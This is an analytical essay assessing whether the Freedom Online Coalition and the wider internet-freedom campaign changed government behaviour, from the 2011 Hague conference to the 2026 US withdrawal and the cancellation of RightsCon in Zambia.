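Fifteen governments endorsed the Freedom Online Coalition's founding declaration at the Hague conference or shortly afterwards. Its fifth-anniversary review, *Looking Back to Move Ahead* (2016), gives 18 members by September 2012 and 30 by mid-2016. The coalition's members page listed 39 in 2024. The coalition's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists 41 in April 2026, without the United States, which had given notice in January that it was leaving.

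The coalition's 41 members make up about a fifth of the UN's membership, well short of the third at which Finnemore and Sikkink expected a norm cascade to begin. The coalition has gained roughly two members a year since 2011, with no sign of acceleration. Several large democracies whose support would matter most, including India, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, have not joined.

The number of members is also weak evidence of persuasion, because governments that qualify to join mostly accept the norm already. Existing members assess an applicant's record on rights online, its votes in international bodies and how actively it promotes internet freedom abroad.

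The Freedom Online Coalition has exerted little peer pressure. In 2022, the Digital Forensic Research Lab at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, reviewed the coalition's first decade in *An introduction to the Freedom Online Coalition*. It found that members had jointly criticised a named country only once, when they condemned a Vietnamese internet decree in 2013. That statement led them to argue about whether to name countries at all, since doing so could complicate their own dealings with those countries. In 2022 they agreed on a procedure that lets each member choose whether to sign a joint statement.

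The new procedure produces more criticism, but it also shows which members don't endorse a statement. When Iran cut off the internet in January 2026, 26 members and one observer endorsed the coalition's statement, and about 15 members did not. At a steering committee meeting the next month, members discussed having their diplomats in Geneva encourage others to sign.

Membership now has one practical use outside the coalition. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which large technology companies set up to keep terrorist material off their services, admits a government to its advisory committee only if that government belongs to the coalition. This is a small case of an institution writing the norm into its rules, and it gives governments a modest reason to remain members.

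### Resolution 20/8

On 5 July 2012 the UN Human Rights Council, a body of 47 elected states, adopted resolution 20/8 without a vote. The resolution, which is soft law, affirms that "the same rights that people have offline must also be protected online", in particular freedom of expression. More than 70 countries co-sponsored it. China, a leading opponent, joined the consensus and argued within the sponsors' frame, but its delegate adjusted that frame by arguing that the free flow of information online depended on its safe flow.

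The claim that the coalition helped comes from its own members. Government officials told Susan Morgan, a consultant who evaluated the coalition in 2016, that it had helped them use diplomatic channels to reach the 2012 resolution. Most of this work happens in private, so they were in a position to know, but they were also justifying their membership.

The chronology suggests that the conferences did not start the UN Human Rights Council's work on free expression online. In June 2011 Sweden read the Council a statement on the subject on behalf of about 40 states, soon after the UN's expert on free expression, Frank La Rue, had reported on it. That autumn, before the conference in The Hague, the Council decided to hold a panel discussion on it. Brazil, Nigeria, Sweden, Tunisia, Turkey and the United States then led the work on the resolution. Of these six, only Sweden and the United States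 were founding members of the Freedom Online Coalition. Tunisia joined in 2012, and the other three never did.

The coalition probably made it easier to gather support for a text that Sweden and its partners would have proposed anyway. The earlier conferences may have helped by introducing officials to one another, since Swedish diplomats had spoken at the one in Budapest, but nobody has documented such introductions.

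The wording then spread well beyond its sponsors. In December 2013 Brazil and Germany put the same sentence into a General Assembly resolution on privacy, aimed largely at American surveillance. The Council returned to the subject every two or three years, and in 2016 it condemned measures that intentionally prevent or disrupt access to information online. Campaigners can now quote that text to any government that shuts down a network, which is how soft law is meant to be used.

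### The Digital Defenders Partnership

The Digital Defenders Partnership is the clearest product of the conferences. American officials announced it in The Hague, and coalition members launched it in Nairobi in September 2012. Hivos, a Dutch development organisation, runs the fund, which supports activists, journalists and organisations under digital attack. By 2022 twelve governments had paid into it, all of them members of the coalition, and its budget was 3.5 million euros up to 2023, according to DFRLab.

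The fund helps people at risk without requiring the government that threatens them to change anything, so it skips most of the chain. It is hard to judge how well the fund works because Hivos has not published a full list of the projects, no doubt partly to protect the people it helps. It is also unclear how much of the money was new, since the United States already spent heavily on internet freedom and might have supported the same groups through its own grants. But the shared fund did bring in smaller donors, such as Estonia and Latvia, that would have found it hard to run such a programme alone.

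### Transparency reports

The Budapest conference gave an existing Google project an audience. Google launched its report there, but in April 2010 it had already put online a map showing how many demands for user data or removal of content it had received from each government.

Other companies were slower to publish reports, with Twitter's first appearing in July 2012 and Microsoft's in March 2013. In June 2013 the press began publishing Edward Snowden's leaked documents on American surveillance, and Facebook, Yahoo and Apple all issued their first reports before the end of that year. Several large telephone companies followed in 2014. The companies needed to show customers that they did not hand over data freely, and they could copy Google's format. The leaks therefore explain the timing much better than a conference three years earlier does. Campaign groups added peer pressure both before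 and after the leaks by ranking companies and giving them credit for publishing such figures.

Of everything the conferences promoted, transparency reports moved furthest from voluntary practice toward legal requirement. One company began publishing them voluntarily, and they became common in the industry. The EU's Digital Services Act, passed in 2022, requires online platforms to report on how they moderate content, including the orders they receive from authorities.

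Transparency reporting has not obviously restrained governments. Google received about 12,500 requests for user data in the second half of 2009 and roughly ten times as many per half-year by 2021. Google's services grew enormously over the same period, so the raw count can't show whether governments became more intrusive. But the simplest hope for the reports was that governments would ask for less once the public could see the figures, and that did not happen.

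### Morgan's evaluation of the coalition

The coalition commissioned an outside assessment as it approached its fifth anniversary. For that assessment, *Clarifying Goals, Revitalizing Means*, Morgan (2016) interviewed 30 people between September 2015 and January 2016: ten officials of member governments, seven people from civil society, three academics, four company representatives and six internet-freedom experts who had no part in the coalition's work. She also held a 90-minute consultation with 14 people at the Internet Governance Forum in Brazil, with no government officials present, and compared the coalition with five similar bodies, including the Open Government Partnership and the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative.

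This design is good for learning what insiders think but poor for measuring effects on censorship. Morgan chose her interviewees from officials and working-group members whose names the coalition supplied. She had been the first executive director of the Global Network Initiative, so she knew the field well and belonged to it. Nobody interviewed officials of the governments the coalition hoped to influence.

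Officials most often named better diplomatic coordination as the benefit of joining the coalition. They could work with like-minded governments, show their own security ministries that cooperation with campaigners was possible, and discuss national security and human rights in the same meeting. An Australian official called the coalition "useful public diplomacy" because it let the government tell others that it was working with many countries. People outside government did not mention this benefit, since they could not see the coordination.

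Most interviewees complained of a lack of concrete results and struggled to name any specific effect. People from outside government spoke of hypocrisy and doubted that signing the commitments made a tangible difference in member countries. Rebecca MacKinnon, who by then directed a project that ranked companies on digital rights, had seen the working groups suggest good practices but no evidence that any government had adopted one.

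Morgan also asked people to rate the importance of the coalition's activities from 1 to 5.

| Activity | Member officials (10) | Civil society (7) | Outside experts (6) | All (30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working groups with other stakeholders | 4.40 | 4.71 | 4.00 | 4.38 |
| Exchange of good practice among members | 4.05 | 4.14 | 3.75 | 4.02 |
| Annual conferences | 4.35 | 3.57 | 2.75 | 3.98 |
| Diplomatic work at the UN | 3.80 | 4.14 | 3.00 | 3.85 |
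| Private meetings with NGOs | 3.80 | 4.00 | 3.33 | 3.73 |
| Digital Defenders Partnership | 3.39 | 3.86 | 4.40 | 3.72 |
| Side events at other meetings | 3.60 | 3.86 | 2.75 | 3.48 |
| Published statements | 3.75 | 3.71 | 3.33 | 3.43 |

The groups are too small for decimal differences in their scores to mean much, but they disagreed sharply about conferences. Officials rated conferences highly and all four company representatives gave them the top mark, while the outside experts ranked them joint last. The outside experts preferred the Digital Defenders Partnership, which officials rated lowest. People who attend conferences naturally think more of them than people who don't, but they may also see benefits that others miss. Published statements, the coalition's main tool for reaching a wider public, came last overall.

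The most serious weakness was that governments promised to uphold the founding principles when they joined but faced no consequences if they broke that promise. Interviewees almost unanimously wanted members to have continuing obligations, and most agreed there should be a way to suspend or remove a member. All five comparison bodies stated expectations and possible penalties for not meeting them. Morgan recommended letting outsiders submit complaints about a member, which that government would have to answer, and in the longer run reviewing each member about every three years. Her model was the Universal Periodic Review, in which UN member states examine one another's human rights records.

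### How the coalition responded

In the Freedom Online Coalition's *FOC Strategic Review Working Group Statement on Independent Report*, members thanked the researchers and promised to consider their advice along with other evidence. The coalition then surveyed its members, and almost all 30 governments replied. By a wide margin, they preferred activity requirements, such as attending the annual conference, to accountability requirements, such as a periodic review of whether they kept their commitments. A strong minority favoured an internal way to raise concerns about another member. In October 2016 the working group that led the review, under British and American chairs, recommended "exploring the possibility" of one.

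In 2017 members adopted a procedure for removing a government. A case goes to the whole coalition, and the government loses its membership only if nobody objects. DFRLab found in 2022 that members had never used the procedure. The survey is the most revealing evidence in the review, because members were explicitly asked to choose between checking one another's conduct and checking one another's attendance, and they chose attendance. There was a reasonable argument for this choice, since governments that expect public criticism from their partners may not join, and a coalition that expels its weaker members loses what influence it has over them. But the argument holds only if members use that influence in private, and outsiders can't tell whether they do.

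### The Media Freedom Coalition

The problem also affected a similar body outside internet freedom, the Media Freedom Coalition, which promotes press freedom and the safety of journalists. Britain and Canada launched it at a London conference in July 2019. It had 50 member countries when *Reset Required?* (Myers, Scott and colleagues, 2022) assessed its first two years. The assessment drew on over 100 interviews, an analysis of news coverage and public statements, a survey of campaigners, and case studies in Sudan and the Philippines. Research councils funded the study, so the researchers did not depend on the coalition for money.

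Evaluators rated the coalition amber/red, the second-lowest of four grades, meaning its work was unsatisfactory in most areas. In two years, members had not publicly criticised a fellow member, despite complaints about Croatia, Slovenia and the United States and a military coup in Sudan. After the Taliban took power in Afghanistan, the other members stopped inviting the country to meetings without announcing it. None of the legal and press-freedom groups interviewed knew of an individual case named in the coalition's statements that had ended satisfactorily. The coalition's statement on Yemen drew 14 tweets and eight online news items in English.

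Myers and colleagues did find some changes in conduct. They concluded that the Maldives and Sierra Leone had improved at home as a direct result of joining the coalition. The owner of a large media group left jail after members and their embassies took up the case privately. An embassy official in one target country said that without the coalition the embassy would have led less on press freedom and made fewer public statements. These claims about what would have happened otherwise come from people close to events and are better evidence than a count of signatures, but they are still testimony, mostly from officials describing their own work.

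The findings suggest that a club of governments can have some effect on small states that want to join, since they may reform to be accepted, as the life-cycle model predicts. The coalition could not discipline established members, and its statements reached hardly anyone. Many interviewees traced some of its most significant effects to private conversations rather than public diplomacy.

### The vote in Dubai

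The first test of conduct came in December 2012, a year after the Hague conference, when the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecoms, met in Dubai to revise a 1988 treaty on how telephone networks connect across borders. Russia, China and several Arab states wanted the treaty to cover the internet as well. They withdrew their most ambitious proposal, but the final package included articles on network security and unwanted bulk messages, and a non-binding resolution on the role of governments in the internet. Of the 144 states entitled to sign, 89 did.

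Of the coalition's 18 members at the time, 14 declined to sign the treaty, while Ghana, Mexico and Tunisia signed. The Maldives is on neither list. The refusals are weak evidence of discipline within the coalition, because 11 of the 14 came from European or North American governments, and almost every such government declined, whether or not it was a member. Kenya, Mongolia and Costa Rica are more informative because their neighbours mostly signed. Kenya had hosted the coalition's conference three months earlier and was one of only three African states to refuse. This is the best sign that a conference affected a government's decision, though Kenya also had a growing technology industry with its own reasons to oppose the treaty.

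The other two African states to refuse were Malawi and the Gambia, which was then a dictatorship under Yahya Jammeh. Belarus did not sign either. Brazil, Nigeria, Tunisia and Turkey all signed in Dubai, though they had led the work on resolution 20/8 five months before. Whether a government signed is therefore poor evidence of its views on free expression. The four governments could consistently support both texts because the resolution concerned people's rights online, while the Dubai argument was largely about whether governments should have more say in running the network. The campaign had joined the two ideas in its speeches, but many governments accepted one without the other.

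### Censorship scores and shutdown counts

Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net* report scores countries out of 100 on obstacles to access, limits on content and violations of users' rights. A country with 70 or more counts as "free". The report has recorded a global decline in internet freedom every year since 2011, throughout the coalition's existence.

*Freedom on the Net 2025* (Vesteinsson and Baker, 2025), the last edition of Freedom House's report with wide coverage, found that conditions had worsened in 28 of 72 countries and improved in 17. The latest edition, *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026), reported declines in 16 of 38 countries and gains in eight. Iran had the largest decline. Its authorities imposed a near-total shutdown for 20 days in January 2026 and another of about 88 days after the United States and Israel attacked the country in February. *Age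 Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) notes that only 9.1 per cent of the world's internet users live in countries that Freedom House rates free.

The two editions are not directly comparable. Freedom House lost its American government funding, paused its coverage of 34 countries and could no longer work with researchers in every remaining country. Staff wrote summaries and consulted outside experts on only some countries. The 2026 funders included the Dutch foreign ministry and Google, which between them had organised three of the six early conferences. The best-known measure of whether the campaign succeeded depends on money from the campaign's founders. This does not show bias, and the report sharply criticises the Netherlands' allies.

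Access Now, the group behind the San Francisco conference, has counted deliberate internet shutdowns with partner organisations since 2016. The total rose from about 75 that year to 296, in 54 countries, in 2024. These totals are not strictly comparable, because more partners now report shutdowns and fewer cases are missed. Each order to cut a network also counts once, whether it affects a district for an afternoon or a whole country for months. India has accounted for a large share in most years because its state and local officials often cut mobile data in a single area, whereas Iran's 88-day shutdown in 2026 would add very little. Even so, the practice has spread to more countries since the Council condemned it.

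### The record of members

The coalition's members include some of the freest countries and some whose Freedom House scores are falling fastest. Estonia had the highest score in 2026. In 2025 Kenya, a founding member, fell six points, the most of any country. Georgia fell four points that year, and Germany and the United States fell three each. Georgia, a member since the 2012–13 Tunisian chairmanship, dropped from "free" to "partly free" in 2026, as its authorities suppressed online activism and criticism of the ruling party. The United States scored 73, four points above "partly free". All of these countries except the United States were still members in April 2026.

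Some conduct by members nonetheless suggests that they feel some pressure from the norm. On 24 June 2024, the day before a large protest in Nairobi, Kenya's communications regulator said it had no intention of shutting down the internet. Connections then failed across much of the country during the protest, and the telephone companies blamed undersea cables. Finnemore and Sikkink treated American excuses over landmines as evidence of a norm, and the regulator's promise is evidence of one by the same test, although it did not keep people online.

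### Why falling scores do not settle the question

The sixteen-year decline in internet freedom does not show whether the campaign worked, because freedom might have fallen further without it. Many things that no conference could have prevented pushed scores down in these years, including cheaper filtering equipment, wars and coups, and the movement of politics onto the internet, which gave governments more reason to control it. Nor do gains in freedom show that the campaign worked. Bangladesh and the Gambia improved most in 2026, but Vesteinsson attributes both gains to the removal of repressive leaders, and neither country belongs to the coalition.

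The simplest fair comparison would pair each member with a similar non-member and compare how their scores changed from before the member joined to after. Suppose a member's score falls from 80 to 74 over ten years, while a similar non-member's falls from 80 to 70. The member lost six points and the non-member ten, so the estimated effect of membership is plus four, even though both scores fell. Economists call this a difference-in-differences estimate. It assumes that the two scores would have changed by the same amount if neither country had joined.

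Several things stand in the way of making this estimate for the coalition:

- Members select themselves, and the coalition selects among them. The five countries with the steepest falls over 15 years, according to Tech Policy Press' *Global Internet Freedom Declines for 15th Consecutive Year*, were Egypt, Pakistan, Russia, Turkey and Venezuela. None is a member, but nobody would credit the coalition with the difference, since governments like these had no wish to join.
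- Non-members were not untouched by the campaign. Resolution 20/8 addressed every state, activists from non-member countries attended the conferences, and Google's reports cover the whole world. If the norm helped people everywhere, comparing members with non-members would understate its effect.
- Data from before 2011 are thin. Freedom House scored only 15 countries in its 2009 pilot, and did not score the Netherlands, which founded the coalition, until 2024.
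- The likely effect is small next to ordinary political change. A change of government can move a score by several points in a year. With 41 members, many of them never scored, a real gain of one or two points would be hard to tell from chance.

Because countries joined at different times, a researcher could learn a little by comparing early members with similar countries that joined later. A better comparison would use governments that applied and narrowly failed, or that prepared to join and then lost an election, since these most resemble members. That would require records of applications and internal debates, which foreign ministries rarely publish. Without such studies, the scores fit both a campaign that did nothing and one that prevented a good deal of harm. They do rule out the larger claim, common in 2010, that the spread of the internet and diplomatic support for it would together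 make the world's networks freer.

### What evaluators learned about funded programmes

Evidence on grants is somewhat better, because a grant has a budget and a list of people it reached. The State Department commissioned DevTech Systems' *Evaluation of the Internet Freedom Portfolio Activities* (2022), which covers its human rights bureau's internet-freedom grants for anti-censorship technology, digital safety, policy advocacy and research. The bureau funded 88 programmes between 2015 and 2021 and chose the 16 that were assessed. The evaluators relied on documents, a survey and interviews with grantees, experts and bureau staff.

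The evaluators judged the programmes effective in all four areas, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because a funder is unlikely to put forward its failures for evaluation. The specific findings are more useful. One technology project trained 59 digital-security trainers from 26 countries, who then helped 480 people at risk. Funding many anti-censorship tools at once gave users alternatives when a government blocked one, but the number of tools also confused some users and left developers competing for money. The funder had worried that criminals would misuse the tools, but the evaluators found no major misuse of this kind in the grants they examined.

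DevTech Systems was most tentative about policy advocacy, the kind of grant closest to norm-building. It reported "glimmers of success" in improving repressive laws and procedures, and expected the full effect to appear only with time. That may be true, but evaluators also write this when a programme has little to show, and its method could not distinguish the two cases. One interviewee said that without American support "we would probably be in a much worse situation than we are today". The evaluation had no comparison case to test this claim, and the interviewee worked in a field funded largely by the bureau's grants.

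The practical lessons were about keeping existing work going. Grantees said donors preferred funding new tools to maintaining ones that already worked, and some said they could not pay specialists even half what private companies offered. The evaluators concluded that the whole field still relied heavily on one State Department bureau for funding.

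## Why did the internet-freedom campaign lose ground?

The internet-freedom campaign relied on the United States for much of its money, diplomatic weight and reputation, and most explanations of its decline start with American conduct. Some critics blame hypocrisy, others over-optimism about what the internet could do, and others the commercial success of American technology companies. Over-optimism best explains why the campaign failed to loosen censorship in authoritarian states. Hypocrisy explains much of the United States' loss of authority after 2013, and commercial success explains why European governments turned to regulation. None of the three explains why the United States left its own coalition in 2026, which had more to do with a change of government in Washington.

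### Why censors did better than expected

Jack Goldsmith's *The Failure of Internet Freedom* (2018) makes the fullest case that the campaign failed. Goldsmith, a law professor at Harvard, separates two principles that American officials had promoted under one name since the late 1990s: governments should leave online business mostly to the market, and they should not censor what people say online. Bill Clinton's administration put less work into opposing censorship because it thought censoring the internet was practically impossible. In 2000 Clinton joked that China's attempt was like trying to "nail Jell-O to the wall".

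Goldsmith thinks the internet-freedom campaign was mistaken from the outset. Everything online passes through companies, cables and people located in some country, and that country's government can fine, block or jail them. The United States had little leverage to stop China doing so, since American companies badly wanted access to the Chinese market. By 2018 China was blocking Facebook, Google, YouTube and Twitter, had domestic replacements for them, and was restricting the private networks that people used to get round its filters. It also had nearly 800 million internet users and four of the world's largest internet companies. China is thus the main counterexample to Hillary Clinton's warning, in her 2010 speech, that countries that censored the internet risked "walling themselves off from the progress of the next century".

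Her warning drew on an older idea, the "dictator's dilemma", which George Shultz, then US secretary of state, had set out in 1985. Rulers supposedly had to choose between letting information in, which would weaken them politically, and keeping it out, which would damage the economy. Evgeny Morozov, the Belarusian writer who had argued the pessimists' side in Budapest, described a way out in *The Net Delusion* (2011), a talk on his book of the same name. He explained that a government need not block the same sites for everyone. If it can tell investment bankers from human rights activists, it can let the bankers read what they like and restrict only the activists. It can tell them apart using data from social networks, where users publish lists of their friends.

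Morozov also doubted that people would use uncensored information as the campaign hoped. About 80 per cent of East German territory could receive Western television, and the most popular Western programmes there were American soap operas. East Germans who could not receive it protested more and applied for more exit visas than those who could. One case from the age of television can't show what the internet does, but it is relevant because Google and Clinton had both used the Berlin Wall as a comparison.

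This explanation fits the dates in authoritarian states better than the others do. China had been building its filters for a decade before Clinton spoke, and Freedom House's scores began falling in 2011, well before the Snowden leaks. It also fits the Arab uprisings. Goldsmith attributes the protesters' early advantage online to government incompetence and inattention. Within a few years Arab governments had reversed that advantage, partly with tanks and partly by learning to use the same technology.

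### Did official sponsorship endanger activists?

Morozov's more serious charge was that the campaign harmed the people it meant to help. In June 2009, during protests over Iran's presidential election, a State Department official asked Twitter to postpone maintenance that would have cut off Iranian users. Morozov found that Russian and Chinese media treated the request as an American attempt to force political change in Iran. Iranian state news agencies then published protesters' own photographs with unidentified faces circled in red, and asked readers to name them. The authorities also studied Facebook and Twitter to see which activists had supporters abroad, and later presented some of this evidence in court.

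Morozov expected the longer-term harm to come from governments replacing foreign platforms with domestic ones. An Iranian on Facebook had some protection, because Iran could not easily make an American company delete a post or hand over data. Once governments saw these platforms as tools of American policy, they had another reason to promote domestic ones that they could control. In the Journal of Democracy in April 2011, Morozov added that technology for defeating censorship might push governments towards imprisoning people, a problem with no easy technical fix.

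Sami Ben Gharbia, a Tunisian blogger living in the Netherlands, made a similar case on behalf of those receiving the support. Shortly before Google's Budapest conference, he wrote on the Tunisian site Nawaat that many people now regarded Western funding and publicity as a "kiss of death". He objected to a Washington institute with ties to the Democratic Party planning to launch a network of Middle Eastern bloggers at the event. He also complained that Western governments, companies and campaigners concentrated on Iran and China and nearly ignored friendly dictatorships such as Egypt and Saudi Arabia. That complaint was a little unfair to Clinton, who had named Egypt and Tunisia in her speech, but American military aid to Egypt continued. In The Christian Science Monitor in 2011, Morozov predicted that Washington would often be training bloggers to oppose police it had also armed and trained.

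The evidence for direct harm comes mostly from Iran and from activists' testimony. Iran's government would have hunted protesters even without an American request to Twitter, and nobody has compared activists who took American support with similar ones who refused it. Morozov's prediction about domestic platforms has held up better, although China and Russia also had commercial reasons to prefer their own companies. Foreign Affairs' *The Political Power of Social Media* (2011) proposed keeping internet freedom as a goal but applying it equally to every regime, instead of using it for quick results in particular countries. This would have been hard for American governments because it meant criticising their allies.

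### Hypocrisy and the Snowden disclosures

In her 2010 speech, Hillary Clinton called for consequences for those who carried out cyber attacks. In the same speech she announced support for tools to defeat foreign censorship, which the governments concerned regarded as interference in their networks. Goldsmith discusses this alongside other American conduct of the time. Seven months before the speech, the United States had established a military Cyber Command. In November 2010 WikiLeaks published cables showing that Clinton had sent directives about gaining access to the communications of foreign diplomats and the UN secretary-general. In June 2012 the *New York Times* reported that President Obama had used a cyber attack to disrupt centrifuges at Iran's nuclear enrichment plant.

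In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists many thousands of its documents. They showed that the agency was collecting the communications of foreign governments and citizens around the world, partly by breaking into networks and partly by demanding data from Google, Yahoo, Facebook and other American firms. Goldsmith describes several ways this damaged the internet-freedom campaign. The United States was conducting the sort of surveillance it condemned elsewhere. The documents also indicated that the NSA was trying to weaken the encryption that the State Department was paying to spread. And governments that wanted more control over their own networks now had an excuse to take it and a guide to how.

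Hypocrisy cannot explain how the decline began, because censorship was already growing before the Snowden disclosures. Its effects are clearest among democracies. European courts made it harder to send personal data to the United States. Brazil and Germany used the campaign's norm against its main sponsor when they put the wording of resolution 20/8 into their UN resolution on privacy. This suggests that the disclosures hurt the United States more than they hurt the norm.

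### An economic project that succeeded too well

David Pozen, a law professor at Columbia, replied to Goldsmith in *The De-Americanization of Internet Freedom* (2018), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Pozen accepted that the American agenda was in trouble but suggested that its success might be a cause. If it was fundamentally a national economic project, it had worked remarkably well. American firms took huge shares of foreign markets, the internet became an instrument of American soft power, and foreign governments eventually felt compelled to fight back. Pozen presented this as one of several explanations and thought that more than one probably applied.

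The two accounts predict different reactions. If censors outmatched a naive policy, the main change should be tighter control of political speech in authoritarian states. If commercial success provoked the backlash, the strongest response should come from places where American firms dominated, and it should target their business. Europe fits the commercial account. By 2018 European regulators had fined Google $2.7 billion over its search business and pursued Apple for $15.3 billion in taxes, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation had imposed privacy rules that firms elsewhere also adopted. The head of Germany's largest media group wrote in 2014, "We are afraid of Google." Most of these measures were not censorship, and European governments stayed in the Freedom Online Coalition while taking them. China fits less well, because American firms never dominated its internet and the Communist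 Party directed its controls mainly at organised dissent.

American conduct towards TikTok also supports the economic reading. In 2024 Congress passed a law requiring the app's Chinese owner to sell it or see it banned. *Digital Solidarity in U.S. Foreign Policy* (Fang and Hwang 2024), a report for the think tank New America, describes the impending ban as abandoning the "freedom to connect" for national security and economic protectionism. The security concern may have been genuine, but Washington had rejected similar arguments from governments that blocked American platforms.

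Pozen also pointed to a contradiction within the agenda. Its promoters saw governments as the source of censorship, but private platforms increasingly decided what people could say, so leaving companies alone could conflict with protecting speech. In 2018, for example, Google and Amazon stopped the encrypted messaging app Signal from using their cloud services to get around state censorship. Herr and Sherman (2020), in *Warring for the soul of the internet*, cite this case as a troubling result of concentrating so much of the internet in a few companies.

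### What the defenders want to keep

Herr and Sherman, both at the Atlantic Council, wrote on the tenth anniversary of Clinton's speech that it had missed or misjudged risks to a democratic internet, including the power of companies, but that its ideals were worth saving. They wanted democracies to protect the internet's basic technical protocols and to work with "swing states" that had not chosen between open and controlled networks.

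Perault (2020), in *Internet Freedom 10 Years In*, offered a warmer defence. Matt Perault joined Facebook in January 2011, the month Egypt shut off its internet, and one of his first tasks was to help write the company's comment. He recalled that Clinton's speech provided a foundation for it. This is direct, if small, evidence that the campaign's framing affected what a company said under pressure. Perault also found the speech less naive than its reputation, since Clinton had warned that the new technologies "are not an unmitigated blessing" and raised threats to privacy and security.

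Perault conceded that the project had failed if the present world is compared with the one Clinton described, but argued that a speech can also set a standard to aim for. That is a fair use of a norm, although a standard judged only as an aspiration can never fail. Perault was also defending the agenda's commercial half, warning that the harms of regulation could outweigh its benefits. David Kaye, a former UN expert on free expression who also replied to Goldsmith, made a stronger argument by looking beyond the United States to the Human Rights Council, regional courts and local activists, who were still demanding access, privacy and security online.

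Fang and Hwang drew lessons from four assumptions behind the "freedom to connect", all of which events undermined: that the internet was the most important technology, that it naturally favoured democracy, that democracies would continue to dominate digital technology, and that companies, governments and civil society wanted the same things. They saw similar optimism in "digital solidarity", the Biden administration's 2024 strategy of building technology and standards with allies. They recommended a narrower technological contest with China, a focus on values rather than on which country was involved, and openness to working with Beijing on standards. Donald Trump's election two months after they published left digital solidarity without a sponsor.

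### How cyber sovereignty became a rival norm

China and Russia were promoting cyber sovereignty internationally before the Freedom Online Coalition existed. In September 2011, three months before the Hague conference, they joined Tajikistan and Uzbekistan in proposing a code of conduct for information security to the UN General Assembly. States would have promised to cooperate in curbing information that incited terrorism, secession or extremism, or that undermined other countries' stability. All four belonged to the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional security body, and in 2015 they submitted a revised version with two more members, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. The Assembly never adopted the code.

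China also started its own conference, the World Internet Conference, which has met every year since 2014 in Wuzhen, a canal town near Shanghai. Foreign officials, executives and academics attend. On the last night of the first meeting, the organisers slipped a draft declaration endorsing internet sovereignty under delegates' hotel doors, then abandoned the draft after some delegates objected. Xi Jinping opened the 2015 meeting and listed respect for cyber sovereignty first among his principles for governing the internet. In 2022 China turned the conference into a permanent international organisation based in Beijing. The method resembles that of the London and Hague conferences, except that the host government tolerates little dissent.

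Cyber sovereignty is easier for governments to accept than internet freedom because it permits them to do what they probably want to do anyway, rather than requiring them to tolerate their critics. Governments can adopt it without being persuaded, so its spread is weak evidence that China's conferences were influential. Herr and Sherman thought that Kazakhstan, Russia and Iran copied Chinese controls because the controls worked. Komaitis (2026), in *Trump Ends America’s Leadership on Internet Freedom*, adds that China spread its model by exporting infrastructure and by working through technical standards bodies and the UN.

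The sovereignty camp's most substantial result so far is probably the global convention on cybercrime, which Russia proposed in 2017 with support from China, Iran and Venezuela, and which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. In *The U.S. Heel Turn on International Cooperation*, Linzer and Bhatia (2026) call the text an unhappy compromise. Both work at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American campaign group that had criticised the treaty for lacking human rights safeguards. They credit the United States and its allies with preventing Russia from getting its full version, and the coalition with giving campaigners direct access to the negotiators. Even so, the treaty will bind the states that ratify it, whereas the internet-freedom declarations are not binding.

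The word "sovereignty" has spread further than the Chinese idea that a state may decide what its citizens read. The EU now pursues "digital sovereignty", by which it mostly means control over European data and the power to regulate foreign companies. Even so, the shared word helps China because it makes national control of the internet sound ordinary.

### The United States leaves its own coalition

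On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations, including the Freedom Online Coalition. In the memorandum, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), he said that belonging to any of them was contrary to American interests. The United States formally notified Switzerland, which chairs the coalition this year, on 10 February. The coalition expressed regret and left open the possibility that the United States would return.

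The administration gave no reason specific to the coalition. Just Security's *U.S. Withdrawal from International Cyber Organizations Weakens Global Cooperation Against Cyber Threats* quotes its complaint that the bodies it was leaving were redundant, wasteful, badly run, or "captured by the interests of actors advancing their own agendas". Officials also accused many of them of following progressive ideology. The article, by a former president of another cyber body on the list, suggests more specific motives. The coalition worked against disinformation, which the administration saw as a cover for suppressing conservative speech, and it had promoted human rights safeguards for AI during the American chairmanship in 2023. The article notes that opposing censorship was one of the administration's stated priorities.

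Critics disagreed about how much the departure would hurt. Just Security's contributor expected it to weaken the coalition significantly. Komaitis, formerly of the Internet Society, thought that the coalition would survive and might even become more plural, but that its statements would carry less weight without a member that could also apply pressure through trade and security policy. Linzer and Bhatia argued that American companies would suffer too, because Washington would have fewer partners to help it resist measures like Russia's attempt to block WhatsApp, which had 100 million users there.

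The withdrawal is a late test of Pozen's economic reading. The administration gave up the diplomatic effort against censorship but continued to defend American platforms from foreign regulation. In December 2025 it revoked the US visas of several prominent Europeans who worked on platform governance, accusing them of pressing American companies to censor. The commercial half of the old agenda therefore outlasted the anti-censorship half, as Pozen's account would predict. This is only weak evidence about what Hillary Clinton's officials wanted, since the people in charge in 2026 opposed much of what those officials had done.

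### The loss of American money

The campaign's first loss was funding. In 2025 the administration closed the US Agency for International Development and made deep cuts at the State Department's human rights bureau, the field's main funder. Linzer and Bhatia report that the cuts reached programmes supporting virtual private networks, which people in Iran and elsewhere use to get round censorship. The cuts also shrank Freedom House's survey.

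The Internet Governance Project, an academic group, responded to Ben Gharbia's article by saying that it had long been uneasy about campaign groups and research institutes relying too heavily on American government money. Critics then worried that Washington would steer these organisations or taint them by association. The greater damage came when a new administration stopped the funding. Other donors have not filled the gap, and some groups that had planned to attend the 2026 RightsCon were already struggling for money.

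### Why Zambia stopped RightsCon

RightsCon, the annual meeting that began as the San Francisco conference of 2011, was due to open in Lusaka on 5 May 2026. Access Now expected more than 2,600 people in person and 1,100 online. Access Now had worked with Zambian officials since 2024, and the government endorsed the event in a press release on 26 April.

According to Access Now's *A statement to our community* (2026), the technology ministry telephoned on 27 April to say that Chinese diplomats were pressing Zambia because Taiwanese activists planned to attend. Immigration officers began telling arriving participants that the conference was off. State media announced a postponement the next evening, and on 29 April the ministry sent a letter by WhatsApp. Several sources told Access Now informally that the conference could go ahead if it moderated certain topics and excluded some groups, including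 the Taiwanese, even from taking part online. Access Now refused these conditions and cancelled the conference.

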